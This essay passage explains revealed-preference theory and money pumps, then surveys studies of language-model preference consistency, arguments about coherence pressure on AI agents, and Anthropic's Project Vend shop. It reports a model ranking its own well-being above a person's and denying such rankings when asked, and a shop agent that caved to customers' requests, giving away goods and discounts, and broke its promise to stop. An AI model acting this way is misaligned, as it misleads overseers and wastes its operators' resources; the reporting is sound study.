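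If every multiplier equals 1, this is the inequality from the cycle theorem. The extra money the shopper paid to get basket k instead of basket l is then at most u(k) − u(l), and he has a potential in dollars. The theorem lets the multipliers differ, so its condition is weaker. Suppose a student spends $6 on four rolls at $1 each and a coffee at $2. The next week he has only $4 and spends it on four rolls, although coffee now costs $1. He has no fixed dollar value for coffee, since it would have to be at least $2 to explain the first week and at most $1 to explain the second. But his purchases satisfy GARP, because four rolls and a coffee would have cost $5 in the second week, more than he spent. The inequality holds if a dollar was worth at least twice as much to him in the second week, when he had less money.

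There are therefore two tests, one that allows wealth effects and one that doesn't. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) similarly distinguishes two notions of a money pump and matches each with its own notion of utility maximization.

### Tastes that a shop cannot reveal

The numbers in Afriat's inequality also give a utility for baskets that the shopper never bought. To find a basket's utility, we calculate u(k) + λ(k) × (the basket's cost at the prices of purchase k − the amount spent on purchase k) for every purchase k and take the lowest result.

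Suppose another shopper spends $8 in each of two weeks. In the first week, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. She could not have afforded either basket in the other week. One utility function that fits her choices scores a basket of x apples and y oranges as the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. Each basket she bought scores 8, and nothing else she could have bought for $8 that week scores higher.

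The minimum of several straight-line functions is concave, meaning that a mixture of two baskets scores at least the corresponding weighted average of their scores. So if some increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a concave one fits too, even if the shopper dislikes mixtures.

Suppose a woman's utility is a² + o², where a and o are the numbers of apples and oranges she has, so she prefers one kind of fruit to a mix of the same size. A man's utility is a + o, so he cares only about the total. With $10 each, both buy 10 apples when apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and 10 oranges when the prices are reversed. If both fruits cost $1, she buys ten of one kind, and he is happy with any ten. Her purchases therefore can't show that her utility differs from his. A choice between 8 apples and a bag with 5 of each fruit would tell them apart. She takes the apples, which give her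 a utility of 64 rather than 50, and he takes the bag. A shop that sells any amount at fixed prices never limits its customers to two such options, because the bundles they can afford form a convex set.

### Two measures of waste

Most people fail the test at some point, so researchers measure how badly they fail. For a cycle of choices, the money pump index adds up how much more the shopper paid for each basket than the next one in the cycle would have cost at the time, then divides by the total he spent on those baskets. The shopper who always bought the more expensive fruit paid $2 too much on each of two purchases and spent $20 in total, so his index is 4/20, or 0.2.

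Afriat's efficiency index, which economists also call the critical cost efficiency index, shrinks every budget by the same factor e until the cycle disappears. The shopper's $10 basket then counts as strictly preferred to another only if the other would have cost less than e × $10. Since the other basket cost $8 each time, the cycle remains for any e above 0.8 and disappears at 0.8. His efficiency is therefore 0.8, meaning that a utility function fits his choices only if he is allowed to waste a fifth of his money.

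The $4 is a real loss if the shopper cares only about his total amount of fruit, because he could have bought the same 6 apples and 6 oranges for $16 by swapping the two weeks' baskets. As with Alice at the orchard, he may have wasted nothing if his tastes changed between the two weeks.

The two measures can disagree sharply. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011), which introduced the money pump index, gives an example in which, in round figures, a shopper buys three baskets for 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. When he bought the first basket, the second would have cost the same, and when he bought the second, the third would have cost the same. When he bought the third, the first would have cost 1 cent. His money pump index is 99 cents out of $1.20, or 0.825. His efficiency index is 1, the best possible score, because reducing the first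 budget even slightly breaks the cycle.

### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied both measures to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped products by brand and combined purchases into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of stockpiling. That gave 325 pairs of periods to compare for each household.

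Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP. Comparing two periods at a time identified 395 of them, and searching for cycles of three or four periods identified the other one. The researchers stopped at four because 26 periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average index over all of a household's violations is hard to compute for large datasets.

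The households' money pump index was typically about 6%, or $12.80 at their average monthly food spending of $213. Even this may make the waste seem larger than it was, because the 6% is a share of only the money spent in the periods that make up a cycle, and the median household had only two inconsistent pairs out of 325. By Afriat's measure, the waste in those cycles was between 2% and 3%.

Some or all of the violations may come from errors in the data. The records contain shelf prices, but about one purchase in seven was made at a different price, mostly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts could produce the violations. They could not rule this out for any violation. When they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could rule it out for about 5% of them. They say the test is biased towards finding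 shoppers rational. It also assumes that a dollar was worth the same to a household at each purchase, which is reasonable for groceries but would be doubtful for rent.

Poorer and smaller households had larger violations. The researchers also looked for changes in taste by comparing purchases of ice cream with purchases of all other food. If people liked ice cream more in summer, violations should have been larger between summer and winter than between winter and spring, but the average index was 1.5% for the first pair and 2.2% for the second. This doesn't prove that tastes were stable, because shops often cut the prices of seasonal goods when demand is highest, which can hide a change in taste.

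### Passing by chance

A shopper can also satisfy GARP without making sensible choices. Suppose someone faces the two budgets from the fruit example and splits the $10 at random between the fruits each time, with every split equally likely. He fails only if he spends more than two-thirds of his money on the more expensive fruit under both budgets. The chance of doing so is 1 in 3 for each budget, so he passes eight times out of nine.

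Echenique and colleagues did the same with their households' real budgets. In a hundred simulations of random shoppers, an average of 3 or 4 out of 494 failed, compared with 396 of the real households.

This is probably because a random shopper spreads money over every brand and ignores prices. When a price doubles, he spends about the same on that brand and so buys about half as much. A shopper who always spends the same share of his budget on each product satisfies GARP perfectly, because he maximizes a Cobb-Douglas utility function. Real households instead buy a few brands at a time and switch between them. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random behavior is a poor standard for judging the test, but they find it hard to think of a better one because there are many ways to be irrational.

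Laboratory experiments avoid much of this problem by using many budgets that cross one another. If an experiment had 25 pairs of budgets like the two in the fruit example, a random shopper would pass all of them at most about 5% of the time. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports an experiment in which 154 people each made choices from 50 budgets, and only 20 people (13%) satisfied GARP exactly. A test strict enough to detect random choices thus also fails most people, so counting who passes is not very informative, and the size of the violations matters more.

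### Language models with a budget

Researchers have given language models similar tests. In a typical task, the model divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into money at different rates, and a coin flip determines which account pays out. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reruns these tasks on four models, varying the rates over 25 rounds. In a second version, the model divides the points between itself and a stranger.

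The best-known result is from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has long since replaced. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each of four areas (choices about risk, time, other people and food), higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

That score alone is weak evidence of how the model weighs its options. A model that ignored the rates and always put 50 points in each account would score exactly 1, because it would be spending fixed shares. The tasks also involved only two goods, and in that case any record that passes every comparison of two purchases also passes for longer cycles. The tasks therefore couldn't have revealed prices that agree in pairs but not along longer routes. *Revealed Rationality* makes the related point that GARP may be a more demanding standard in richer settings,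 where it is much easier to collect data from models than from people.

The model received 100 points in each question and could not keep any for the next one, so an answer that wasted half of them would have left it no worse off.

A language model's consistency also depends on its instructions. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen, in which telling models to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It also cites Seror (2024), who found that models differed when the choices were moral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the results of such tests as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also notes that the theory is difficult to apply to these tests, because Afriat's theorem concerns one agent choosing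 from explicit budgets, while the tests treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then fitted a utility to each event. In their statistical model, each utility varies randomly around an average, so the larger the gap between two averages, the more reliably a language model should pick the event with the higher average.

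They found that more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. In larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes.

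To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities, for example the number of lives saved in a given country. For each good X they fitted a curve

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b,

with a and b depending on the good, and looked for the quantities of two goods with equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan, and put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When someone asks it directly, the same model may deny that it values one country's people more than another's.

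An exchange rate such as ten to one holds at every quantity only if the two goods have the same a. For example, if X has a = 2, Y has a = 1, and b is zero for both, then 2 units of X are worth 4 of Y, but 10 units of X are worth 100 of Y.

These rates can't show whether a model's rates agree along different routes, because the researchers calculated them from a single fitted utility function, and rates calculated that way always agree. The evidence for consistency has to come from how well the function predicts the model's answers. That is a fairly loose check, because it is easy to predict which of two outcomes a model will choose when they are far apart in utility. A model could give ten to one by one route and seven to one by another and still give the predicted answer to nearly every question.

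The question format also makes it hard to recognize incomplete preferences. When models had no clear preference, they tended to give the same letter whichever order the options came in, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and support this by showing that the utilities fit much better when the two orders are averaged into an even split. But a model with a price gap might answer in the same way. Adding a small bonus to one option would distinguish indifference from a price gap, as it did with Ada and Ben.

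Their results on delay don't fit well with the claim that larger models are more consistent. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some other sum in 1 to 60 months. Larger models' answers came closer to a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such models give considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting is also a well-known cause of inconsistent choices over time. Suppose a model divides the value of money by 1 plus the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which is worth only $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because these are worth about $107 and $77. If it keeps discounting this way as time passes, it will pay a penny now to arrange for the later sum and another penny to switch back a year later, even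 if its preferences at any one moment contain few cycles.

The researchers varied the wording of the questions they gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The rankings remained very similar across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and when the questions appeared in the middle of long software records. However, every version asked the model to pick one of two outcomes. The model never received the kayak or the money, and it gave up nothing when it chose.

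### Prices by different routes

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, directly tested whether the prices a language model gives agree when it is asked for them in different ways. They were concerned with software that asks a language model what a person would pay and then shops or plans for that person. They gave six models a short description of somebody's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other offered two items at listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

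Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $250 for one flight and $330 for another. If the listed prices are $220 and $360, the first flight costs $30 less than the person would pay and the second costs $30 more. When asked how much the second price must fall to make the two offers equally attractive, the model should therefore answer $60. This checks whether its answers to the two kinds of question agree. In another test, Ford and colleagues asked for the price change between two offers both directly and in two steps, through a third offer. The two steps should add up to the direct answer.

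They assumed that the person has a fixed dollar value for each item, which is the potential in the cycle theorem. They asked each of 300 questions 15 times, averaged the answers, and found the dollar values that best fit the averages, much as Jiang and colleagues did with films. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices, averaged over three descriptions of a person. The last two columns show how often the two answers differed by more than chance would explain.

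| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Routes disagree | Question types disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% |
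| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% |

No model's answers fitted a single set of dollar values. The small errors for flights and apartments are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the fit was very flexible there. For each description of a person, 19 values were adjusted to match 38 average answers for flights, but only 3 to match 23 for hotel rooms.

Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest rates of disagreement and the largest error for hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes disagreement harder to establish. For the same reason, the high rates for Claude Opus 4.8 don't show that it was the least consistent. The three closed models had smaller errors for hotels and apartments than the three open-weight models. This somewhat supports the claim that consistency grows with capability, but the pattern doesn't hold for flights,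 and even the best model was off by about a fifth for hotels.

In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favored different offers. The researchers also took four gradual changes, such as a change in a single feature of an item, and split them into 2, 8 or 16 steps. For every model, the sum of the values it gave the steps was further from the value it gave the whole change with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. If a model valued each step $2 too high, for example, 16 steps would add $32 to the total. If the model traded at the prices it stated, a trader could profit by selling it the improvement in small steps and buying it back in one.

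Ford and colleagues acknowledge that four gradual changes are too few to establish a general rule. They also don't claim that people would do better, since people's own statements about what they would pay vary with the question. Their test assumes fixed dollar values, so wealth effects could make a perfectly consistent person fail it on something as expensive as an apartment. Wealth effects matter less for the flights and hotels, where the models' two answers still disagreed. The money belonged to an imaginary customer, so the study measured whether a model can describe somebody's prices consistently, and a model lost nothing by answering badly.

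### Whether the ranking affects a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and the saving of lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. These results replicate the central finding of *Utility Engineering*, that a single ranking describes a model's stated choices well.

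They then tested whether the models would work for the outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. This outcome came from the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was at stake for each.

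The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, and a larger gap in utility didn't raise the win rate. Promising to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than promising nothing. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models to try hard, the entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that instruction, so the models could write better entries and the judges could recognize them.

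This looks like waste under the resource argument. If a model preferred the outcome and could have written better without giving anything up, it passed up a better chance of getting that outcome. The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they reacted to some promises. When the prize was money for a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking in a questionnaire isn't evidence that a model has goals that motivate it elsewhere.

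That conclusion is well supported for the writing tasks, but it may not extend to every kind of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available, because of the cost. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. None of these experiments gave a model a balance that it could run down, as some tests of AI agents in business and trading do.

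## Which trades an AI agent meets, and whether they push it towards consistency

An agent with inconsistent prices may never lose anything by them, because it loses only if people or events present it with a series of trades that returns it to where it started with less. Even after such a loss, it may not change its behaviour. The theorems establish only whether a series of trades could exploit the agent. A forecast that AI systems will become consistent also depends on whether they will meet such a series and whether the loss will change them.

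Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that rationality requires an agent to satisfy some axiom, while writers on AI safety use them to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy it. The philosophers need only one possible situation, however far-fetched, in which an agent that violates the axiom would lose. Predicting how AI systems will behave requires knowing how often such situations arise and how much the agent would lose in them.

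### A rough estimate of the pressure

Coherence pressure is the tendency of losses from inconsistent choices to make an agent more consistent, through training, selection or the agent's own corrections. Suppose an agent meets trades that exploit it f times a year and loses L each time. Removing the inconsistency costs C once, and keeping its prices consistent afterwards costs K a year, for example in extra computing. Over T years, the change is worth making if

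T × (f × L − K) > C.

The pizza customer loses a penny each time he trades round his circle of toppings. If he is offered the whole circle of trades once a month, he loses 12 cents a year, or $6 in fifty years, so it would hardly be worth spending an afternoon making his preferences consistent. If a company's purchasing software handles 10,000 orders a day, and inconsistent prices cost it $2 on one order in a hundred, the company loses $200 a day. If engineers can remove the fault for $20,000, and the extra checks cost a tenth of a cent per order, the company saves $190 a day and recovers its money in about three and a half months.

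An agent usually has many inconsistencies, which differ in how often they come up, how much the agent loses each time, and how many resources a repair takes. A sensible designer starts with the repairs that save the most for the resources they use, and stops when the next repair would use more than it saves. We should therefore expect an agent to be most consistent about choices it makes often and for high stakes, and to keep some inconsistent prices for things it rarely trades.

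The frequency of these trades can also change, because a trader who finds a profitable loop has a reason to come back. If a developer runs a million copies of the same model, a loop that works on one will probably work on the others, so the pressure towards consistency could go from almost none to a lot as soon as somebody finds it.

### Who offers the trades

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, which will probably make them harder to exploit. But he sees no benefit in being immune to exploitation that never happens. To run a money pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences and be willing and able to exploit them. If the agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them.

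He adds that people usually take advantage of each other without using money pumps. Employers use economic power, fraudsters give false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. An agent with consistent prices is still open to all of these.

Bales also points to institutions that survive fierce competition despite being exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, and so can a series of democratic governments. He infers that the losses are small, or that voting has benefits that outweigh them, but admits that this is far from decisive. Boards may also survive because they seldom vote again on a plan soon after rejecting it, so they rarely complete a cycle.

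Wentworth thinks looking for an exploiter is a mistake, because the world offers trade-offs all the time. The bacterium *E. coli* can't sign contracts, and most of the energy it wastes escapes as heat. Another organism couldn't collect that energy by trading with the bacterium and would have to rebuild its metabolism instead.

A cell can lose energy in a loop. To break down sugar, it attaches a phosphate group to a sugar molecule, using one molecule of ATP, the substance that carries energy around the cell. To build sugar, it removes the phosphate group without getting the ATP back. If both reactions run at once, the sugar returns to its original form and the cell has lost one ATP. Biochemists call this a futile cycle, and cells mostly prevent it by slowing one reaction while the other runs. A bacterium that wastes energy grows more slowly than its neighbors, even though nobody trades with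 it. In a discussion with Wentworth, another participant suggested that this kind of pressure makes a design more consistent over many generations, without changing any individual.

So an agent can face pressure to be consistent even without a trader. But Bales notes that losses without an exploiter give the agent reason to be consistent only in situations that naturally arise, while an adversary could target any inconsistency it had.

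Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that an observer can show that a real agent has completed a loop. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he considers the familiar circular trip through San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, at $50 a leg. The agent comes back slightly older, with memories of the trip and perhaps a sunburn. An agent could care about these differences without contradicting any theorem, though we would normally ignore them. The usual axioms also concern preferences at a single moment, so they don't require an agent to want the same things tomorrow as today.

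Ngo concludes that formal coherence is not a good way to predict real-world behavior. He later wrote that he was rethinking the details but stood by the general argument. He is right that the trip doesn't prove the agent inconsistent by its own standards. But the $150 is spent whatever the agent thinks of the trip, and a developer paying the fares would have a reason to change the agent.

### Foresight, refusal and memory

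An agent can keep circular preferences without losing money. The simplest way is to refuse every trade. This works only for an agent with no running costs. A shopkeeper who refuses every trade, for example, still owes rent.

A less drastic way to avoid exploitation is to demand a margin on each trade. The agent that paid 3 and 2 for two steps and then accepted 4 to return to its starting point loses 1 on each lap. If it pays 0.34 less for each of the first two steps and asks 0.34 more for the third, it gains 0.02 per lap, and nobody can drain it. But it also refuses trades on which it would have gained less than 0.34. Its underlying valuations are as inconsistent as before, so exploitation can make an agent more cautious without making it more consistent.

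Looking ahead also helps, but not always. The pizza customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. Suppose he has an onion slice and knows that a trader will offer him a free swap to mushroom, then a free swap to pineapple, and then the chance to pay a penny for onion. He can see that if he accepts pineapple, he will then pay the penny for onion. He would rather keep the mushroom slice than have onion and a penny less, so he accepts the first swap, refuses the second and loses no money.

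Gustafsson designed a different pump for customers who think like this. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he calls it the Upfront Money Pump. The customer again has an onion slice and knows about all the offers in advance. The trader makes up to three, and the series ends as soon as the customer accepts one:

- to keep his onion slice and pay a penny;
- to swap it for pineapple;
- to swap it for mushroom.

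If he refuses all of them, he keeps the onion slice for nothing. But he knows he would accept the mushroom if he reached that offer, because he prefers it to onion. So when the trader offers pineapple, he is choosing between pineapple and mushroom, and he would take the pineapple. This means that when the trader first asks for a penny, he is choosing between keeping the onion for a penny and ending up with pineapple. He prefers the onion, so he pays a penny to keep a slice he already has.

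Gustafsson considers the Upfront Money Pump more convincing than another pump for planners, in which the trader repeats offers that the customer has rejected. In that other pump, the customer has to trust his own future judgment even after seeing himself choose irrationally. In the Upfront Money Pump he pays immediately, so the argument doesn't depend on what he would think after a mistake. If adding a penny to an option wouldn't change the customer's preferences, a longer version can make him pay more than $1,000,000 for something he could have kept for free.

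A customer who never looks ahead is safe from this pump, because he won't pay a penny for his own slice, likes onion more than pineapple, and accepts the mushroom for free. A trader therefore has to know how the customer plans as well as what he prefers, since the ordinary pump works on someone who doesn't look ahead and the Upfront Money Pump works on someone who does. The Upfront Money Pump also requires the customer to know about all the offers and believe that they will stop when he accepts one. Such a pump is good evidence about rationality, which is Gustafsson's concern, but an AI agent is unlikely to meet one by accident.

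Memory protects the customer against both. If he follows his earlier rule of never going back to a topping with less money than before, he also refuses to pay for his own onion slice. Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, which this rule violates. For a forecast, whether that makes the rule irrational matters less than whether it is easy to follow. Software that keeps a record of its trades may need very little computation to follow it, while a language model that can process only a limited amount of text at once may forget what it held a few thousand messages ago.

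### Whether a loss changes the agent

Shah argued that any behavior can count as maximizing some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behavior, because it can make some behaviors more likely than others. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants and believes, not only on how an observer could interpret its actions. She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect only the second couple to drive off once they agree.

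Her main example is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its owner. It offers to pay $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 a week for a membership no better than the one the assistant could have had for $5, losing at least $52 a year. If the assistant simply wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison, then its own wish to save money is a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a taste that explains its choices.

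Grace sees three ways such losses could lead to more consistent agents. An agent could make itself more consistent, its makers or the process that produces it could do so, or consistent agents could outcompete others.

#### Self-correction

AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to make itself consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it can't inspect its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must take the loss as a reason to become consistent, and it must be able to change its preferences.

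It isn't obvious that the agent will take the loss as a reason to change. The agent judges that a lap round the circle costs it a penny, but also that each step was worth taking. It could conclude that its circular preferences are wrong, or that going round the circle is worth a penny. Grace isn't sure that an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

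Bales raises a further difficulty for an AI system that designs its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, for example, it will pay to swap C for A, which its designer regards as paying to make things worse. The system therefore has a reason to leave its successor inconsistent, which counts against Omohundro's expectation that such systems would remove their own money pumps. A system that cares enough about small losses might still remove its money pumps, but it would have to give up something it wants.

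#### Correction by developers

Developers don't face this problem, because they judge the losses by their own preferences. Grace gives the example of an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI system buys her one for $15 because it values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. The owner and the system together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change it, even though a system that always values red balls more on Tuesdays may be perfectly coherent. AI Impacts observes that it is less clear in this case that coherence adds anything to the developers' wish for a system that shares their preferences. Their changes will make the system consistent only if the preferences they give it are consistent.

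Grace and AI Impacts believe that the pressure towards consistency is real but don't know how strong it is. AI Impacts says it may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that they keep making the choices Allais described. She doesn't think this settles much about AI, because well-designed computers have quickly learned to do things that took people far longer to learn.

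#### Competition

Competition can make a population more consistent even if no member of it ever changes. Suppose two firms reinvest everything they earn and differ only in that one loses 1% of its capital each month through inconsistent prices. After ten years, it has about 30% as much capital as its rival. But if it also has a better product that earns it an extra 1.5% a month, it ends up almost 80% larger than its rival. Competition favors the firm that grows faster overall, and growth depends on many things besides consistent prices.

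Competition can also ruin a consistent agent. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and anyone can bet on it at even money. An agent that maximizes its expected wealth will stake everything on heads each time, because each dollar it stakes returns $1.20 on average. After ten tosses, it has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times its original wealth, and otherwise it has nothing. Another bettor always stakes a fifth of her money on heads, on a friend's advice. She never goes broke, and in the long run her wealth grows by about 2% per toss.

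Her rule is also the best one for an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. So competition over many rounds selects for a certain way of choosing, but an agent that chooses that way by lucky habit does as well as one that calculates. Competition also eliminates many consistent agents whose utility functions don't suit long-term growth.

#### The price of consistency

Bales thinks that making an AI system fully immune to exploitation will probably take more effort than it is worth, because developers could use that effort to improve the system in other ways, such as teaching it to reason better about finance. Calculating expected utility exactly is also impractical. An agent that tracks only 30 true-or-false facts has more than a billion possible states of the world to consider. It can describe the world more coarsely or use approximations, but both have drawbacks. Bales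 therefore expects AI systems to come closest to maximizing expected utility in situations they meet often, especially where there is a serious risk that somebody will exploit them.

He also denies that an unexploitable agent must maximize expected utility. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some catastrophe, and will still pay a penny when the risk is 0.1%, or one in a trillion. No ordinary utility function fits these choices, because the value of removing the risk shrinks with the risk and eventually falls below that of a penny. But the agent gets something it wants each time it pays, so it never suffers a sure loss. Its preferences violate the axiom of continuity, and Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump for that axiom. He regards this as the most straightforward failure of the argument that competent AI systems will maximize expected utility.

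#### Capability and the "hot mess"

Greater intelligence might even make an agent less consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms, and suggests that an agent that sees finer distinctions in the world has more ways to contradict itself. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued in 2023 that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of misalignment. In the survey-style tests of language models, however, larger models gave more consistent answers about a fixed list of outcomes.

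A 2026 paper from Anthropic revived the phrase, but it measures how much a model's errors vary between attempts, which isn't the same as waste. The pizza customer makes the same three choices every time and still loses a penny on every lap. Someone who picks tea or coffee at random each morning wastes nothing if she likes them equally. Variation does cost money if the agent both buys and sells. If its price for a ticket varies between 45 and 55 cents for no reason, a customer can buy from it at 45 and sell back at 55.

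Critics of the paper objected that "coherence" can mean at least two things. The first is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, and in this sense a ten-person firm may be more coherent than Google. The second is how many actions the agent can combine towards one end, where Google is far ahead. Efficient use of resources concerns the first, but the companies that build AI agents mostly want the second, because they want systems that can complete long tasks.

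### A shop run by a language model

In a 2025 experiment, part of *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. It was instructed to make a profit and to consider itself bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs charged it by the hour for physical work such as restocking.

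Claudius lost money, and Anthropic lists different kinds of mistakes it made. One customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It wasted a chance to gain about $85, but nobody exploited Claudius. Claudius also gave discount codes to customers who asked for them, and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube.

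The closest thing to a money pump was the trade in metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost. Its steepest loss came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. In the notation of the cycle theorem, this is a two-step loop in which the shop goes from having no cube to having one and back again, ending with less money. But ignorance of the costs explains the loss at least as well as inconsistent prices do. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know whether Claudius would keep buying for $100 and selling for $80 if it could see both prices. None of the mistakes that Anthropic lists involves a circle of three or more trades.

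The discounts may not have been waste when judged by Claudius's own preferences. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If Claudius preferred pleasing customers to making a profit, the discounts satisfied that preference at Anthropic's expense.

The losses did little to change Claudius's behavior. When an employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount even though they made up 99% of the customers, the agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It met some of the requirements AI Impacts gives for self-correction, since it knew about the problem and claimed to want to fix it, but it had no reliable way to alter its own behavior. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it relied on notes, and Anthropic says that learning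 and memory were substantial challenges.

#### What the developers changed

Anthropic described the shop's second phase that December in *Project Vend* (2025). By then, its staff and Andon Labs had moved the shop to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and improved its tools so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. They also made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. This fits Grace's idea that developers respond to losses even if the agent doesn't. Anthropic and Andon Labs changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better information, but neither cause requires the agent's preferences to change.

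Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which insisted on a profit margin of at least 50%. This rule protects an agent with inconsistent prices in the same way as the 34 cents did. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop the whole price instead of a fraction of it. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The pressure against discounts and giveaways had partly moved the losses to refunds and credits, and Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of the manager.

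The customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so exploitative trades became less frequent. Some staff had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. Gold would be a good test for a real money pump, because anyone can resell it. If Claudius bought a bar at the market price and sold it for $50 less, a customer could repeat the trade until the shop ran out of money.

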